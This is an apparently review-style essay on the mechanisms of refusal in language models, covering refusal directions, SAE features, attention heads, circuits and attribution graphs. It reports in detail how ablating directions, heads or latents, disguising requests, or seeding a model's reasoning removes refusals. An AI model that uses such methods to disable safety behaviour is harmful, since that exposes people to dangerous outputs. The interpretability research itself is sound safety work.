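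The second half of this inference has a problem, because "No" is also a negative reply. A direction that favours negative replies would keep the answer at "No" whatever happened to the judgment. A reader raised a similar point online, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting tokens that express refusal in the context. Their slides support this reading, since adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No" when the request was to make a bomb. The test shows convincingly that the two directions do different things, but not that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged.

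Other results raise doubts about what each direction represents. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harmfulness directions at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the readings. A request ending in "bomb" and one ending in a question mark can give different activations there for reasons unrelated to harm. Some signal probably remains, because after correcting for the last token, the readings still agreed well between models trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are also hard to explain by token identity alone.

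The refusal direction may in turn carry a good deal of information about harmfulness. Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that Gemma-2-9B wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. The direction between these groups had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. Both directions came from a template token, where they should have been similar if they captured only refusal. The exact number is uncertain, because false refusals gave less stable directions and one comparison using *XSTest* gave a cosine of 0.39. Still, a direction that stops refusals of harmful requests may be a poor guide to why a model refuses a harmless one, such as a request to kill a Python process.

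*HARC* (2026) builds on the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions. It describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two, so that recognising harm should lead more reliably to refusal.

### Two components in Gemma-2-9B

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether a direction can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which Gemma-2-9B usually declines or deflects. They trained a linear classifier to separate each category from ordinary questions, which gave two directions about 75° apart. With ten examples per category and 3,584 dimensions, some linear classifier will always separate the groups perfectly, so the angle is weak evidence without the interventions that followed.

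The main intervention added the harmful-minus-ordinary direction while the model answered questions about itself. Safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words or phrases per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals mentioned harm and illegality instead of its being a language model. The opposite intervention, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect. This supports the finding of Joad and colleagues that direction affects style, and holding the prompts fixed makes the comparison cleaner. The experiment used only ten test prompts for each intervention strength, though a similar effect appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

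### The case for non-linear structure

All these accounts use directions, which are linear. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has non-linear structure. They took activations from six models of up to about 3 billion parameters and projected them into fewer dimensions using PCA, which is linear, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are not. They scored how well each projection separated harmful from harmless requests, where 0 means complete overlap and about −1 means very clean clusters. The best PCA scores were between −0.40 and −0.51, and the best UMAP scores were between −0.65 and −0.89.

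These scores do not establish that the models use anything non-linear. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together, which tends to produce compact clusters. PCA finds the directions with the most variance, which need not be the ones that separate harmful from harmless requests. A linear classifier in the full space might separate the groups perfectly even if the PCA map does not. In the smallest Qwen2 model, PCA separated the groups best at the first layer, which suggests that the score partly reflects the wording of the two datasets. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their maps cannot show which differences affect refusal.

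Refusal is still likely to involve non-linear computation. Transformers contain many non-linear operations, and removing one of two directions at right angles can still affect the other through later layers. It is harder to determine whether a linear description leaves out something that matters for controlling or predicting refusal.

### Sparse autoencoders

One way to look inside a direction is to break it into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large collection, called its dictionary. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z₁, …, z_k, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

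x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k + b + ε

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction learned in training, b is a constant and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The entries in the list are called latents, or features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents at once. Researchers hope this will make each latent stand for something recognisable, such as a request for malware. They usually guess a latent's meaning from the texts that activate it most. They can test its effect by setting its strength to zero, rebuilding the activation and running the rest of the model on the result.

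There is a simple relation between latents and the difference in means. If we average the equation over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtract, b cancels:

r = Σⱼ (mean harmful zⱼ − mean harmless zⱼ) dⱼ + difference in mean error

A refusal direction is therefore a weighted sum of latent directions, plus an error. Two categories of refusal can involve the same latents with different weights, and so have quite different directions.

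Joad and colleagues propose that refusal latents form a shared core, with a tail that affects style and subject. For each category of request, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active, just before the reply began, on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. The average of the top ten latents' directions could steer the model towards refusal, while random sets of latents had much weaker effects. Some of the top latents recurred across categories, and others seemed specific to one, such as harassment or requests for unsupported media.

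The evidence for the size of this core is less persuasive. They compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and found that any two of the 11 lists shared between 767 and 977. But Khindkar and Povarova used an SAE of about the same size for the same layer, and only about 91 of its latents are active on a typical token. A list of 1,000 probably includes many latents that are rarely active in either group, and overlap among those is weak evidence about refusal. The lists for *XSTest* and incomplete requests share 849 latents even though their directions are almost at right angles.

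The labels are uncertain too. Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name each latent based on the 20 prompts that activated it most, and the names changed with the dataset. One latent appeared to detect public smear campaigns in the combined data and unsupported media requests in another dataset. It may respond to several unrelated things or to something these prompts share, such as the model's upcoming refusal.

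Khindkar and Povarova used latents to test whether their two components are separable. Removing 250 latents associated with harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing 250 latents associated with questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. However, a language-model judge classified many of the responses that replaced refusals of questions about the model as deflections, and the change in compliance was too small to distinguish from zero.

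They interpret the results as favouring two circuits over two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. But I would expect separate effects in the middle layers in either case, and one of their results fits the shared mechanism better. At layer 31, removing the latents associated with harmful requests also affected responses to questions about the model, which could happen if the two paths had joined by then.

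### From harm features to refusal features

Researchers can also use latents to trace how one step in a model's computation leads to another. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identified latents that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for seven categories of harmful request. Seven of these latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The paper calls these refusal features and the rest harm features. Suppressing the refusal features stopped refusals more effectively than suppressing the harm features, even within a harm feature's own category.

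They then suppressed the harm features, and the activity of the refusal features at the template tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of latents 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, also fell much more than under the random control. So the harm features help to activate the refusal features, which fits the order that Zhao and colleagues proposed.

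Yeo and colleagues sorted the latents into harm features and refusal features by how many categories they appeared in, so a latent for harm in general would have been counted as a refusal feature. They also suppressed latents by multiplying their strengths by a negative number, which goes further than setting them to zero. The experiment shows that harm features can influence refusal, but its percentages do not measure how much an ordinary refusal depends on them.

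Their jailbreak results also suggest that the balance varies between models. They compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, refusal features in Llama were 40% less active and harm features only 10% less, much as one would expect if the model recognised the harm but did not refuse. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% less active and harm features 49% less, so the disguise weakened both substantially.

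### Features that become active when others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the same two models in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* and found redundant features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. Attention heads can compensate for one another in a similar way.

Backups cause problems for both methods of finding important latents. A backup is inactive in ordinary refusals, so a ranking by activity will miss it. Removing it from a normal run will change nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. Removing a main latent can also have little effect, because the backup takes over. Researchers have to remove both to see that the model needed at least one of them. A list of latents that are active during refusal therefore omits backups that would keep refusal going if the main latents were removed.

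It also gives better evidence of non-linear behaviour than a map of activations does. A backup's contribution depends on whether another feature is present, so researchers cannot calculate the effect of removing both by adding the effects of removing each.

### Are features another level of description?

Describing a mechanism by single latents is a finer version of describing it by directions. Each latent's decoder vector is a direction in the same activation space, and a refusal direction is approximately a sum of such vectors. The main difference is that a latent can be inactive, usually because its encoder value falls below a threshold, whereas a dot product with a refusal direction gives a number for every activation. Researchers can therefore use latents to describe something as present on one request and absent on another.

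Connected latents form a circuit. When Yeo and colleagues trace an effect from harm features to refusal features, they describe steps in a process, even though they do not name the heads and MLP sublayers that carry it out. Features are smaller units for describing either a direction or a circuit, so they do not need a fourth level.

These units depend on the dictionary. In feature splitting, a small dictionary might have one latent for dangerous requests, while a larger one has separate latents for weapons, drugs and fraud. In absorption, a related problem, a general latent stays inactive on some examples it appears to cover because a more specific latent activates instead. Either could change the conclusions about refusal. Dangerous requests would seem to share a core latent in the small dictionary and to use category-specific latents in the larger one, even though the model was the same.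 Yeo and colleagues used a dictionary with 32 latents per activation dimension for Gemma and 8 for Llama, so finding seven shared features in one model and ten in the other is weak evidence that the models differ.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how fragile a decomposition can be. It compares refusals with wrong answers, so its refusals may have more to do with missing knowledge than with safety. One latent, which appeared to write the opening token of the refusal, was the only one whose effect the study confirmed by intervention. Another was active on 97% of refusals and seemed to represent apologies, but steering with it never produced an apologetic opening. The dictionary captured only half of the variance in the activations, and according to the study, splitting and absorption may affect which latents it found. Repeating such an analysis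 with several dictionaries would show which parts of the decomposition persist.

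## Experiments on attention heads, layers and circuits

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, using activation patching and related methods to find the heads and neurons that contribute most to refusal. This gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so they studied directions instead. They later suggested that the search was hard because there may be no circuit devoted to refusal. Models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, which seems to adjust existing circuits or shift activations instead of building new circuits.

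### Six heads in Llama 2

Two members of the team, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, described their early experiments on Llama 2 7B in *Refusal mechanisms*. They used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", and scored refusal by subtracting the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "Sorry". They then copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. As expected, this raised the score at the object word in early layers and at the last token in late layers. It also raised the score in layers 5 to 15 at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn. Most of the signal at this token came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of these heads had the strongest effects.

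Copying only the outputs of these six heads into a request for a pie recipe made the model partly refuse. It offered to help but warned that it could not suggest illegal ingredients. Doubling the copied outputs made the model refuse outright. It also refused to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying that a teddy bear is a living being.

Arditi and Obeso also tried the reverse, replacing the six heads' outputs on harmful requests with outputs from harmless ones. Separately, they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly in both cases. The heads could induce refusal but were not necessary for it, as one would expect if other heads can also induce it.

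However, subtracting the six heads' average signal from the residual stream did suppress refusal. Unlike silencing the heads, which removes only their own output, this can also cancel what other components add in the same direction. A direction can therefore be a better target for intervention than the heads used to find it.

### Safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, reported much larger effects from single heads. They studied Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, two chat models built on the same base model, with 1,024 attention heads each. They scored each head h on a harmful request q by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the head:

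score(q, h) = KL(p(q) ‖ p(q without h))

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The model nearly always starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if removing a head changes the distribution a lot, it probably moves the model towards an answer. But a head can also score highly because removing it makes the model produce nonsense, so they had to check the generated replies too.

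They also looked for heads that mattered across a whole dataset. They collected the last layer's activations on all the harmful requests and extracted the main patterns with singular value decomposition. They repeated this with each head ablated in turn and added up the angles between the old patterns and the new ones. To find a group, they started with the head that produced the largest total, tried adding each of the others, and kept the best one. They repeated this step, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. This search can miss two heads that back each other up if neither matters until the other is ablated.

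Zhou and colleagues ablated the top-scoring attention head for each request, which raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna. When they instead chose heads for a whole dataset, ablating one head in Llama 2 raised the rate by 58 to 63 percentage points, and ablating three raised it by 68 to 72. Ablating larger groups had less effect because the model began to produce nonsense. Most of the 1,024 heads had almost no effect when ablated alone.

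The loss of helpfulness appeared small. Scores on five standard tests of reading and reasoning fell slightly, and usually less than after two common methods of pruning a network. But these tests use short answers, so they may miss damage to longer replies.

The results depend heavily on how a head is ablated. For the figures above, Zhou and colleagues made the head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. If a head normally gives 90% of its attention to the word "bomb", then at the last token of a 20-token prompt this ablation cuts that to 5%. The head still writes to the residual stream, but most of what it writes now comes from other tokens.

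When Zhou and colleagues instead scaled a head's output down to almost nothing, the dataset-level effect on Llama 2 was between −1 and +3 percentage points, even for groups of five. The two methods' top-ten lists also overlapped very little. They suggest that the important heads extract information about harm, and that other parts of the model can make up for a missing output. But a flattened head may also disrupt refusal by writing a misleading signal. In that case, the flattening experiment shows that the head can interfere with refusal, not that refusal normally depends on it. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) likewise found that removing up to 20 heads chosen by their attention patterns changed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models.

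Another experiment fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, the chat model remained nearly as safe as before. The heads that carry information about harm may therefore have formed largely during pre-training, while other weights hold most of what fine-tuning added.

### A search that found no clean circuit

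*Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, a small unpublished study by Tan, looked for the components that write the refusal direction and those that use it in the first-generation Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. Tan used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as a plan to start a gang and a plan to start a business, and measured refusal as the logit of "I" minus the average of all the other logits.

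Patching the whole residual stream showed that only the activation at the harmful word mattered up to about layer 6, and only the activation at the last token mattered after layer 12. Between those layers, the important information moved from the harmful word to the last token. Patching large groups of components supported this account. Early MLPs mattered at the harmful word, middle-layer attention and MLPs mattered at the last token, and late MLPs then helped turn the signal into a reply.

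Patching any single attention or MLP sublayer had almost no effect, possibly because many components each contribute a little. Tan held the activation along the refusal direction at various levels and found that the model refused clearly from about 6 upward. The activation was normally about 11 on harmful prompts and about 4 on harmless ones. If a dozen components contributed equally to that gap of 7, removing one would lower the activation from 11 to about 10.4, and the model would still refuse.

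### Self-repair

Tan also proposed self-repair, in which later components change their output to make up for a missing one. Suppose three components write 4, 3 and 3 units along the refusal direction, for a total of 10. If we remove the first and nothing else changes, 6 units remain. If the other two respond by writing 4.5 each, the total is 9, so they have made up three quarters of the loss. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the first component contributed 1 unit instead of 4.

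To test for this, Tan set the activation along the direction to zero at different layers. The activation recovered in later layers, and it recovered more when the ablation was at an earlier layer. After ablation at layer 5, it returned almost to its original level.

This is weaker evidence for self-repair than it seems. In normal runs, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts grows steadily from layer 3 to layer 12. An ablation at layer 5 therefore comes before most of that difference has been written, and later layers would restore much of it just by writing their usual amounts. In the example above, erasing the first component's 4 units still leaves 6 for the others to write. To establish self-repair, a researcher would have to show that later components write more after the ablation than in a normal run.

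Self-repair and ordinary redundancy both make single-component experiments misleading, but they require different follow-ups. If several components always write the same signal, researchers can add up their normal contributions. That sum would miss self-repair by backups that are normally dormant, like the features Prakash and colleagues found, so researchers have to remove components in combination to detect it.

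### Eight heads that worked on one format

Tan had more success patching heads as a group. Of the 48 heads in the middle layers, eight attended substantially from the last token to the harmful word. Replacing their outputs on harmful prompts with outputs from the matching harmless prompts closed about 90% of the gap in the refusal metric, and the model stopped refusing. The reverse patch closed about 70% of the gap but made the model refuse only one of three harmless requests.

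When Tan tried more varied prompts, patching the eight heads that had looked like the core of a circuit still moved the refusal metric but did not reduce the refusal rate. Tan's explanation is that the heads were specific to the format of the original prompts, which always ended with the harmful word. Other requests may put that word earlier or spread the harmful meaning over a whole sentence, so the model may need other heads to recognise them.

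The metric may also be partly responsible, since a patch can lower the logit of "I" without changing the decision to refuse. Either way, a circuit that explains 90% of the effect on a template may predict very little about how the model handles other requests.

Tan called the project "a largely negative result" and doubted that a clean refusal circuit exists. The study used one small model and a handful of paired prompts, which is too little evidence to settle that question. It shows that a narrow set of prompts can easily make a circuit look cleaner than it is.

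### From components to the refusal direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, connected the two levels by asking which components build the refusal direction. Since components only add to the residual stream, the difference in means r at the input to a layer is the sum of the differences that everything upstream contributes:

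r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The terms come from the embedding and from each attention and MLP sublayer in the earlier layers. As a baseline, Siu and colleagues removed r from the residual stream at one layer. They then removed it from the outputs of individual components before those outputs entered the stream, and looked for a small set of components that gave nearly the same effect.

They began by intervening on all upstream components, then dropped components from the intervention one at a time. They first dropped those that mattered least to the activation along r, then those that mattered least to the rate of harmful answers. They stopped when dropping any other component would lower that rate by more than five percentage points. They tested the final sets on 512 new harmful requests.

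| Model | Components in the set | Effect kept | Harmful-answer score when acting on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 (37.9%) | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 (28.2%) | 90.9% | 34.6% |

In Gemma and Phi, acting on the larger, left-out group of components did almost nothing, as the last column shows. If every component contributed equally, it should have worked at least as well as acting on the selected group, so some components clearly matter more than others. In Mistral and especially Qwen, the left-out components also had a real effect, which Siu and colleagues attribute to greater redundancy.

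Acting on fewer components also caused less damage in Phi. Removing r from all upstream components lowered its accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 28.1 on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. Acting on only the selected components, with r limited to about half its coordinates, lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on MMLU and 1.4 on GSM8k. In the other three models, both interventions did little damage.

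Attention and MLP sublayers seem to play different roles. The largest single contributions to r came from attention, which tended to write along the direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. MLPs often wrote along it on both. This is consistent with attention conveying whether a request is harmful, while MLPs add a push towards refusal that varies less between the two kinds of request.

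### Is a third of the components sparse?

Siu and colleagues call these sets sparse and conclude that models do not encode refusal diffusely. But a set of ten components covers ten whole sublayers, and each MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons that also do other work. In Mistral, the set includes all eight MLPs immediately before the layer that supplied the direction, and in Phi it includes nine of the ten MLPs before that layer. These results point to a broad band of middle layers, which is more specific than the whole network but much less specific than three heads out of 1,024.

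Siu and colleagues also report that the refusal direction itself is sparse, because about half of its coordinates preserved most of the effect. This is weak evidence. They chose the largest coordinates, which held 95% of the vector's squared length. In a random vector with normally distributed coordinates, the largest 55% would also hold about 95%, so the refusal direction is barely more concentrated than a random vector. Their control experiment rotated the direction at random but left the activations alone. This amounts to testing a random direction, which would be expected to fail whether or not the original was sparse.

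### Sufficiency without minimality

Siu and colleagues base their argument on sufficiency, meaning that acting on the selected components is enough to stop most refusals. This does not imply that those components are enough to produce a refusal. The sets account for only 50% to 63% of r, but removing that much could still push the signal below the level at which the model refuses.

The researchers also removed r from the outputs of the left-out components, so that only the selected set could still write along the direction. Gemma and Phi almost never gave harmful answers under this condition, so the set's contribution was apparently enough to keep them refusing, but it was often not enough in Qwen.

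A minimal set is one from which nothing can be dropped without losing the effect. Siu and colleagues do not claim to have found the smallest such set, and their results show why it would be hard to find. At the start of the behavioural search, omitting any single component made almost no difference, and individual components began to matter only after most of the others had been removed. On 55% to 73% of the steps, at least two candidates were effectively tied. When the researchers broke ties at random, they got different sets with similar effects. For each model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some.

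The recurring components are therefore better supported than any complete list. The results also depend on the search settings. Siu and colleagues say that the rate of harmful answers stays within about five percentage points across the settings they tried, but the rates they report fall by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models under the loosest filter. A researcher can use a sufficient set to find where an intervention will work, but unless the set is also minimal, some of its components may be unnecessary. A later section covers proofs that several circuits can fit the same behaviour.

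### Circuits before and after the direction

A finer description lists edges, where an edge is the contribution of one component to the input of a particular later one. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, split the computation in Qwen2.5 7B at the refusal direction in layer 15. They looked for edges that build the signal along the direction and for others that turn it into a reply. They scored a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of a lost effect that comes back when only its edges keep their normal values:

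faithfulness = (circuit only − damaged) / (normal − damaged)

Before layer 15, a connected circuit of 699 edges, or 0.27% of the 260,956 candidates, restored 98.8% of the signal along the direction after the researchers had removed it throughout the model. The comparison with Siu and colleagues is loose because the models and tests differ, but it shows how much the apparent sparsity of a circuit depends on the unit counted, since a few hundred edges can involve a large share of the sublayers.

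The researchers then tested how much the circuit depends on the direction. When they disabled the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, the log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Disabling random circuits hardly changed the log-odds. With the highest-ranked edges still disabled, they restored only the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

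This is good evidence that the direction and the circuit can describe the same process at two levels. The 94% is less surprising than it looks, though, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had chosen the edges for their effect on that direction. Edges that influence refusal in some other way would not have ranked highly. The result shows that this circuit works mainly through the direction, but it doesn't show that every refusal does.

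Knowing the direction also made it easier to find a compact circuit. Splitting the search at layer 15 gave a circuit of 10,699 edges with 85.6% faithfulness. A direct search from input to output found a connected circuit that was about as faithful only at 21,605 edges.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied what happens inside a model after researchers add or subtract a refusal vector. In three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, about 8% to 11% of the later edges carried at least 85% of the steering effect. In the Gemma and Llama models, they also compared vectors from three methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector also worked well through the circuits found for the others.

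Different directions at the same layer can act through largely the same later components. This strengthens the case for a shared control, which similar refusal rates alone could not establish.

A steering circuit may still leave out important parts of ordinary refusal. When Cheng and colleagues fixed every attention pattern at its unsteered value, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so the vector mainly changed what the heads copied rather than which tokens they attended to. In ordinary refusal, the model first has to find the harmful part of the request, a step that steering bypasses by adding a refusal vector at every token. Attention patterns are likely to matter more for that step.

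### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces the steps between features on a particular prompt. Researchers first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP sublayers using only a few active features at a time. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to a chosen output token, and discard the weakest links. Unlike a list of heads, the graph includes a guess about what each step represents.

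In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced what led it to output "I", the word that usually opens its refusals. On a request for bomb-making instructions, features related to bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those features activated features for dangerous requests, which led to more general features for harmful requests and refusals, and then to "I". Yeo and colleagues later found a similar link from harm features to refusal features in smaller models, but the graph shows more of the steps in between.

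A graph can also show that one feature suppresses another. When the Anthropic team asked Claude about an unfamiliar person, features that roughly mean "can't answer" were active. These features seem to be on by default in conversations, and features for familiar people or topics turn them off. So when Claude declines to answer because it lacks knowledge, the main cause may be that nothing has suppressed its default response. A refusal direction alone would not show this suppression.

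The team tested parts of these accounts by changing features and checking how the reply changed. Activating "known answer" features on the question about the unfamiliar person made Claude invent an answer. But the changes often had to be large relative to the features' normal activity, which the team took as a sign that the graph captured only part of the mechanism. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar test on three borderline prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Steering with an "infectious disease" latent made the model refuse a laboratory request it would otherwise have answered, and the refusal's wording matched the latent.

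The Anthropic team also compared graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently influenced refusals, and they fell into loose groups by meaning. The team suggested that refusal is more complicated than a single linear yes-or-no classifier. This fits the evidence for several refusal directions in other models.

These graphs have a large gap because they take the attention patterns on a prompt as given. They can show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to that position. The graph missed the most important step in one of the Anthropic experiments, where suppressing a group of features made Claude refuse when the researchers held its attention patterns fixed, but continue complying when the patterns could change.

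A graph also leaves out inactive features, so it explains a refusal better than a failure to refuse. If Claude answers a harmful request, researchers have to look separately for the refusal features that stayed inactive and work out what would normally have activated them. For the same reason, the graph leaves out backup features that become active only after damage.

Each graph also covers only one prompt and one output token. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, combines information across responses into graphs for whole models. Recurring steps are easier to look for in a combined graph, but the graph may join steps that never occur together in one reply. Researchers would still need to intervene on individual prompts to find out whether a model uses the whole path.

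## Comparisons across models and training methods: refusal as a distributed disposition

The remaining account treats refusal as a disposition, a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions. The standard example in philosophy is fragility. A fragile glass breaks when struck, and it is fragile even if nobody strikes it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), being struck is the stimulus condition and breaking is the manifestation. For refusal, the stimulus is a request of a certain kind and the manifestation is declining it.

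The glass also has a molecular structure that makes it break. The philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) called this the causal basis, meaning the property or combination of properties that, together with the stimulus, is enough to cause the manifestation.

David Armstrong held that a disposition is the same thing as its basis. Prior and colleagues held instead that a disposition such as fragility is the property of having some basis or other, so a glass and a china cup can both be fragile despite their different structures. On their view, two chat models can share a tendency to refuse even if different mechanisms produce it.

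### When a tendency does not show

On the simplest analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. A well-packed glass is a problem for this analysis, because it would survive the blow and most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition.

Jailbreaks raise the same problem. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for bomb instructions but answers a disguised one. We could say that it has a general tendency to refuse such requests, which the disguise masks, or that it tends to refuse only plain ones. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour once we specify whether the request is disguised, so stating the conditions matters more than choosing between the descriptions.

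Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This fits refusal well because it allows one model to be more disposed to refuse than another. But the proportion depends on which cases we count and how we weight them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a serious difficulty for the proposal. Anyone who reports a refusal rate on a test set has made both choices, often without defending them.

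### Two claims that need separate evidence

Calling refusal a distributed disposition combines two claims. The first describes the behavior to be explained, which is that the model as a whole tends to refuse certain requests under certain conditions. This claim is empty unless the conditions are stated, since "the model refuses because it is disposed to refuse" explains nothing. Once they are stated, the claim is false if they don't predict which new requests the model refuses.

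The other claim, about the basis of refusal, is that so many parts contribute to it that no short list accounts for it. A short list would refute this if changing only the listed parts stopped the model from refusing varied requests and left its other abilities intact, and if activity in those parts alone could produce refusal. Failing to find such a list is weaker evidence for the claim than finding one would be against it, because the search may have missed it.

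The second claim also depends on the unit of analysis. If a hundred attention heads all write along one direction, refusal is spread across heads but concentrated in activation space.

### Many heads and one direction in OLMo-3

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson reports this combination in OLMo-3 7B, a chat model from the research institute Ai2. Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much each attention head writes along the refusal direction at the last template token. The leading head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. One of the top ten wrote against refusal. MLP sublayers supplied 38% of everything written along the direction at that position.

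Yet removing the direction reduced OLMo-3's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero. The heads all contribute to this one direction, so removing it can stop refusal however many heads there are. The figure of 67 heads measures contributions in a normal run. Because of self-repair and the refusal threshold, we can't infer from it how many heads someone would have to remove to stop refusal.

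The form of the ablation also made a large difference. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction only from the output of layer 16, and refusal rose from 62% to 78% of 100 harmful requests. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in coherent text. Removing random directions changed no decisions. The two tests acted at different layers (19 and 16), so the form of the ablation may not fully explain the difference. Still, the effect of removing the refusal direction clearly depends on how or where it is removed.

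### What refusal responds to in different models

The same study compared three families, measuring refusal and also accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgment.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral accuracy before | Moral accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

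Reblitz-Richardson concludes that how easily refusal can be removed depends on the model family. The Llama row is weak evidence for this, because in the replication described earlier, removing a single layer's direction got Llama 3.1 8B to answer 97% of harmful requests. The two results may differ because of the choice of vector or the method of removal. Llama's loss of moral accuracy is more informative. Removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%, so the refusal direction in this model seems to carry something that moral judgment also depends on.

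Patching experiments support the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson built a set of directions from contrasts between morally loaded and neutral texts, then copied only the part of the activations along those directions between closely matched requests. In OLMo-3, increasing the set from 1 direction to 16 raised its share of the full patching effect on moral judgment from 5% to 66%, but its share of the effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%. A single harm direction accounted for 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to respond to a fairly narrow sign of harm, which the study calls harm-keyed routing. In Llama, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, which suggests that refusal there draws on broader moral content. Qwen fell between the two.

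The sample was small. For OLMo-3, the study pooled 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for its direct comparison of refusal with judgment ran from −7 to 39 percentage points. The levelling-off appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 new ones, but the interval includes zero.

If the account is right, the models should differ in what they refuse as well as in how they refuse, and there is some sign that they do. When requests kept similar wording but the user's intent grew worse, OLMo-3 refused at most about 17% at any level of severity. In a comparable test, Llama refused nine out of ten harmful requests. Both models have a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but under different conditions.

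### GPT-OSS-20B and its written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so refusal can arise at more points. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to consider safety policies in this text. Reblitz-Richardson tested three refusal directions on the model, using varied requests that had not been used to find the directions. Removing the end-of-prompt direction coherently overturned the 4% of refusals mentioned earlier, while removing a direction from the last token of the reasoning overturned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning text eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, which disrupted the model's other behavior as well.

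Changing the reasoning itself had a clearer effect. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused all seven requests tested. Starting with an argument that a harmful request was acceptable overturned six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. The samples are small, but they suggest that the text the model has already written helps produce the refusal.

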